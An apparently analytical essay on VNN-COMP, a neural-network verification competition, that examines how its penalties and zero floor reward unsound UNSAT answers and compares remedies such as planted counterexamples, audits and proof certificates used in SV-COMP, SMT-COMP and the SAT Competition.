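The simplest fix would be to remove the floor at zero and let negative totals count, but that would punish some harmless errors severely. Agate, a new tool in 2026, scored −97,530 points on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. The best tools scored 10,800. Without the floor, Agate's score there would have been −903 on a scale where the best tool gets 100. Its developer says in the competition report that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples produced invalid witnesses. The organisers would have to treat such errors separately before removing the floor.

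### An openly unsound entrant

SobolBox is a good test of the scoring because its developer describes its UNSAT answers as unsound. The tool spreads sample points evenly through the input region, then runs optimisers from the points with the most extreme outputs. It treats the lowest and highest outputs it finds as the limits of the network's range and returns UNSAT if no violation fits between them. The true range may be wider, so an UNSAT answer means only that a thorough search found no violation.

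In the regular track of 2026, SobolBox received credit for 204 UNSAT answers. Two of its results counted as incorrect, and it scored 450.8 points overall. Ladner and colleagues list its UNSAT answers by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Network inputs | SobolBox's UNSAT answers | Most by any other tool | SobolBox's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 115 | 139 | 84.4 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 59 | 59 | 100.0 |
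| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100.0 |
| cGAN | 5 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 400 to 800 | 1 | 45 | 29.0 |

The cGAN benchmark checks networks that generate road images showing a vehicle at a chosen distance. SobolBox doesn't have to complete a proof, so it had an answer for every query. It gave nine UNSAT answers against eight each for α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, which makes it look as if it proved more than any verifier. According to the run times for individual queries, the other tools together proved all nine properties, but none of them finished all nine within the time limit.

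The other 12 properties in the benchmark were false. SobolBox found valid counterexamples for ten of them, so its two bad results were on the remaining two. The published totals don't show whether it returned UNSAT on those or supplied witnesses that failed the check. The two penalties reduced its benchmark score from a possible 95 to zero.

SobolBox's other 195 UNSAT answers also agree with proofs from other tools, since α,β-CROWN settled every query in those four benchmarks. So at most two of SobolBox's 206 possible UNSAT answers (about 1%) were wrong. Even with both errors exposed, its UNSAT answers earned an average of about 8.4 points each before the floor applied. If both bad results were UNSAT answers, SobolBox would have scored about 276 points by returning "unknown" instead of UNSAT every time, so its unsound answers added roughly 174 points.

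Exposing more wrong answers would not have changed this, because guessing raises the expected score even when d = 1, as long as fewer than one guess in 16 is wrong. A penalty for wrong answers can discourage careless guessing, but it can't distinguish an accurate guess from a proof.

SobolBox's accuracy probably comes from the small number of inputs, because a search can cover a region with two to five dimensions quite well. The safeNLP networks have 30 inputs, and SobolBox did much worse on them in 2025. That year the organisers published two sets of results. The official set allowed no numerical error when they reran a counterexample to check that it violated the property, while the other allowed an error of one millionth.

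The following table applies both rules to SobolBox and to NNV, which came first on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark under the exact rule. It assumes all penalties were for UNSAT answers.

| Tool and benchmark, 2025 | UNSAT answers | Refuted with tolerance | Average points, exact rule | Average points, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox, safeNLP | 816 | 403 | 5.9 | −69.0 |
| NNV, CIFAR-100 | 190 | 19 | 10.0 | −6.0 |

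Under the looser rule, 403 of SobolBox's answers, about half, conflicted with a counterexample. The exact rule exposed only 21 of these conflicts. This is close to the coin flip in the first example, with d at about 0.05 instead of 0.1. Some of the 403 conflicts may concern properties that are true by a tiny margin, so the number of false proofs is uncertain. Because of the floor, the 382 additional penalties lowered SobolBox's overall score only from 593.3 to 529.0.

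### Using answers that are already known

The competition already includes benchmarks with known answers, but the organisers still wait for a competing tool to expose an error. All 50 properties in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench were false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for each. Under the official exact rule, CORA nevertheless received credit for 18 proofs and NeuralSAT for 12. The organisers could have rejected all 30 wrong answers by checking the answer key. Both the 2025 and 2026 reports say the organisers will explore using known answers as ground truth.

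Known answers would also settle disputes about numerical tolerance. In 2026, a counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns its finder points but can't refute another tool's UNSAT. Zhou and colleagues trained their networks to score the wrong class 0.01 above the correct one at each planted point. That margin is a hundred times the tolerance, so rounding is unlikely to invalidate the counterexample.

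A separate soundness benchmark does little to discourage guessing on the other benchmarks, because a tool can skip it or score zero on it and still keep all its other points. The planted instances would work better if the organisers mixed them into every benchmark and kept their locations secret.

A few planted counterexamples would be enough to give a tool that always guesses UNSAT a negative score. Suppose a fraction f of a benchmark's properties have planted counterexamples and nobody can expose a wrong answer on the rest. The tool then earns 10(1 − f) − 150f points per instance on average, which is negative once f exceeds 1/16. In a benchmark with 200 instances, 13 planted ones would be enough, because the tool would gain 1,870 points and lose 1,950. With a limit of 100 seconds per instance, the planted ones would add at most 22 minutes to each tool's running time.

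The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, kept instances with adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to help identify unsound results. But a tool can run an attack first, return SAT where it finds a counterexample, and guess UNSAT on the rest. To catch such a tool, the planted counterexamples have to be hard for attacks to find.

Networks with planted counterexamples also have to be hard to recognise. Otherwise, a developer could write a tool that returns "unknown" on any network resembling SoundnessBench and guesses everywhere else. To prevent this, the organisers would need to plant counterexamples in networks with the same layers and input sizes as the rest of the benchmark, but training such networks for large images takes far more computation than SoundnessBench required. Even then, a verifier with a real bug may time out before it returns a false proof, as most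 did on SoundnessBench, so planted counterexamples are better at deterring guesses than at finding bugs.

Secrecy is also difficult because six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 competition report belong to teams that entered tools, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed that year's SoundnessBench. This doesn't mean that anyone has cheated, but it would be better if someone from outside the competing teams made the planted instances. They could also publish the generating program in advance and draw its random seed after the teams submit their tools. The competition took a similar precaution in 2025, when teams had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public.

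### Penalties that fit the error

The organisers counted 1,135 bad results in the 2026 regular track, 955 of them from Agate. That total is a poor measure of unsoundness because at least some of Agate's errors were invalid witnesses.

The organisers could publish separate counts at almost no cost, because they already have each tool's answers and witness files. At least four categories would be useful:

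- an UNSAT answer that a valid counterexample refutes
- a SAT answer without a readable witness
- a witness outside the allowed region
- a witness inside the region on which the network satisfies the property

These categories describe what went wrong with the submission, so the organisers can assign them even when nobody knows the correct verdict.

The penalties for unsupported SAT answers and wrong UNSAT answers could also differ. Under the current rules, a SAT answer earns points only with a valid witness, so treating an unsupported SAT as "unknown" would not encourage guessing. An UNSAT guess can earn 10 points without any evidence, so it needs a deterrent.

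There is a case for keeping a smaller penalty for bad witnesses, because a bad witness can be a sign that the tool misreads networks, and a false alarm can waste a user's time.

Disqualification would solve the problem of the zero floor, because one exposed false proof would remove a tool from the whole ranking. It would also be harsh, since eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 had at least one bad result, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, which had one on SoundnessBench. If the rule had covered every bad result, Vibecheck would have won instead. If it covered only wrong UNSAT answers, the organisers would first need separate counts for each kind of error, since the published total doesn't show which kind α,β-CROWN made.

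Teams might respond to such a rule by entering only benchmarks they had already tested thoroughly. The competition would then have fewer false proofs but also reveal fewer bugs. A rule limited to repeated errors, or to errors a team can't explain, would discourage teams less but require more judgment from the organisers.

Tools that don't attempt a proof could have their own category. This would suit SobolBox, whose developer is open about its method. The category might also apply to some answers from NNV and its successor n2v, since both include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The reports don't show which of the two tools' UNSAT answers came from that method, so each tool would have to label its answers.

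### Correcting old results

A false proof may be discovered only after the competition. The organisers added a note about Marabou's unsound results on vision transformers in 2023 but left the scores unchanged. If they revised the scores, d would become the probability that anyone exposes the error within some longer period.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of this in each of five years, independently. The chance of it happening at least once is then 41%, and a coin-flip guess that earned 2 points on average under the original rule would lose about 23. In practice the chances would not be independent, since attacks that miss a counterexample this year may miss it next year too.

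Checking old answers against new counterexamples would take little work, because the organisers publish the result files and many benchmarks return each year. Whenever a tool finds a valid counterexample, a script could search earlier results for UNSAT answers to the identical query. This wouldn't work on benchmarks whose instances change from year to year, unless the organisers also ran current tools on the old instances. They would also need to set a cut-off date after which rankings are final.

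The vision-transformer benchmark would be a good place to start. In 2026, ACT returned UNSAT on all 200 of its queries and scored 100, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123 proofs. On CIFAR-100, ACT had only 35 proofs and α,β-CROWN had 127. ACT may have a method that works especially well on transformers, and nobody has refuted any of its 200 answers. But Marabou's perfect score in 2023 showed that a false proof on this benchmark is unlikely to be found during the competition.

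### What other competitions require

Competitions for other kinds of solver have dealt with the same problem, and several rely more on evidence than on large penalties. In 2024, SV-COMP, the competition for software verifiers, gave 2 points for a correct proof and deducted 32 for a wrong one. By the same calculation as before, guessing raises the expected score when qd is below 1/17, almost the same threshold as in VNN-COMP. But SV-COMP's tasks come with expected verdicts, so a wrong answer rarely goes undetected. Tools also supply witnesses, which separate programs called validators try to confirm. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026), the report on the 2026 competition, lists three verifiers and a validator for a newly introduced task format.

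When SMT-COMP, the competition for SMT solvers, began in 2005, its organisers determined in advance whether each formula was satisfiable. The first rules penalised incompleteness less than unsoundness because the organisers considered completeness harder to achieve. Later editions have ranked solvers first by fewest errors and then by most correct answers, so a solver with one error finishes behind every solver with none. This is less drastic than disqualification, but it doesn't limit how many places a solver can lose.

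SMT-COMP has also added tracks in which solvers provide evidence. By 2023 it had a track that validated solutions to satisfiable formulas, and that year it introduced a Proof Exhibition Track. In another track, solvers return an unsat core, a subset of the formula's conditions that contradict each other. Under the 2025 rules, a core earns no point if no solver can verify it.

VNN-COMP could adopt a similar rule and give no points for an UNSAT answer that no other tool confirms. This would remove the reward for an unmatched false proof, but also the reward for being first to prove a hard property. On the challenging-certified-training benchmark in 2026, for example, α,β-CROWN would have lost credit for at least two proofs. The rule would have had no effect on SobolBox, because other tools confirmed all 204 of its credited UNSAT answers. Tools that share a library could also confirm each other's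 mistakes.

CHC-COMP, a competition for solvers of logical rules called constrained Horn clauses, reports confirmed and unconfirmed answers separately. In the preliminary results of its 2026 model validation track, an answer of "true" counted as correct only if at least one SMT solver had validated the model behind it. The organisers marked the other "true" answers as unconfirmed rather than incorrect.

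In 2025, SMT-COMP required any team that built on somebody else's solver to submit the original as well, so that the organisers could measure the improvement. In 2026, it also required the derived solver's source code. The stated aim is to let others reuse the improvements, but access to the code would also help with an audit. If a derived verifier proved far more than the original, an auditor could check the changed code first.

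The SAT Competition, for solvers of true-or-false formulas, has the strictest requirement. For years, its main track has required each UNSAT answer to come with a proof that a separate program accepts. A correct guess without a proof earns nothing, an outcome that VNN-COMP's penalties can't achieve.

### How a program checks an UNSAT proof

A checker for neural network proofs only has to confirm each step, not find the proof. Isac and colleagues added tree-shaped certificates to Marabou and describe how to check them. The checker first compares the original query with the constraints at the root of the tree. It then visits every branch, confirming that any intermediate result follows from a permitted rule and that each final branch contains a contradiction.

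The property y ≤ 1.2 on the one-input network y = ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x) shows what such a contradiction looks like. A counterexample would need y ≥ 1.2, and the proof splits the region at x = 0:

- If x ≥ 0, then y = x. Adding y ≥ 1.2 and −x ≥ −1 gives y − x ≥ 0.2. But y − x is zero on this branch.
- If x ≤ 0, then y = −0.5x. Adding y ≥ 1.2 and half of x ≥ −1 gives y + 0.5x ≥ 0.7. But y + 0.5x is zero on this branch.

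The certificate only has to store the split and the multiplier for each inequality, here 1 and 1 for the first branch and 1 and 0.5 for the second. The checker does the addition itself. Finding suitable multipliers can take a solver a long time, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic.

Besides lost branches, the checker can catch bounds that are too tight, because they lead to a contradiction that it can't reproduce. A checker that read the network file with its own code could also catch errors like the wrong pooling stride in auto_LiRPA, because the constraints at the root would not match the network.

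The checker can have bugs too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou itself, is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't affect the result, and the theorem prover can in principle verify the checker's code. It is slower than the C++ version, and its code had not been fully verified when the paper appeared.

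### The cost of requiring proofs

The proofs are large even for small networks. In the experiment by Isac and colleagues, the 113 ACAS Xu queries produced an average of more than 12,000 branches each. Many of the intermediate results that a verifier records are unnecessary to the proof. The later method by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues removes those first, then looks for other unnecessary steps.

Producing a proof can increase the verifier's running time by up to 20%. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, a tool that needs more than 83 seconds without the proof might then not finish in time. The organisers could avoid this by timing the verdict and the proof separately.

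*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher et al., 2025) reduces the work in another way. The method replaces the network with a simpler one whose outputs cover all of the original's, and refines the simpler network if it is too crude to prove the property. For the small network, the line 0.75 + 0.25x could serve as the replacement, because it is never below y and never exceeds 1. One part of the full proof shows that the simpler network covers the original, and the other shows that the property holds for the simpler network.

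Their algorithm tries to produce a proof only after a verifier has returned UNSAT, and the verifier doesn't need to produce proofs itself. This would suit a competition, since teams could keep their fast tools and generate certificates afterwards.

Proof certificates still have narrow coverage. Isac and colleagues' 2022 certificates handle linear and piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, so they could not have exposed Marabou's false proofs on vision transformers. Marabou did not compete in 2026, and none of the thirteen entrants' descriptions mentions proof certificates. Duong and colleagues have also developed a way to generate and check proofs, and two of them make up the NeuralSAT team, so at least one entrant has the expertise to produce certificates.

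Requiring certificates immediately would therefore exclude most of the field. It would also penalise some correct answers, since 16 of the 113 certificates in the 2022 experiment contained at least one branch that failed the check. Isac and colleagues suggest replacing a failed branch with a proof from an SMT solver.

### Auditing a sample of answers

The organisers could start by asking for certificates for a random sample of UNSAT answers. Suppose they select each answer with probability a, and the tool loses 150 points if its team can't supply a valid certificate. A tool that only guesses has no proof, so each guess earns 10 − 160a points on average, whether or not it is right. Auditing slightly more than one answer in 16 therefore makes guessing unprofitable. This would work on SobolBox, unlike a penalty that applies only to wrong answers.

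Honest tools would lose much less. If 14% of their certificates failed for numerical reasons, as in the 2022 experiment, and one answer in 16 were audited, they would lose about 1.4 points per answer and still earn about 8.6.

The thirteen tools in the 2026 regular track received credit for 13,202 UNSAT answers, so the sample would contain about 825. The organisers would need to limit the time for producing each certificate. Otherwise a team could guess during the competition and look for real proofs only after learning which answers were sampled. The organisers would also have to apply these penalties to the overall score, because the floor on each benchmark's score would protect a guesser here too.

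The audit could begin with ReLU networks and carry no penalty until more tools can produce certificates. The organisers could label each UNSAT answer as certified, confirmed by a tool with separate code, or unconfirmed. Readers would then see how many of ACT's 200 answers on the vision-transformer benchmark are unconfirmed.
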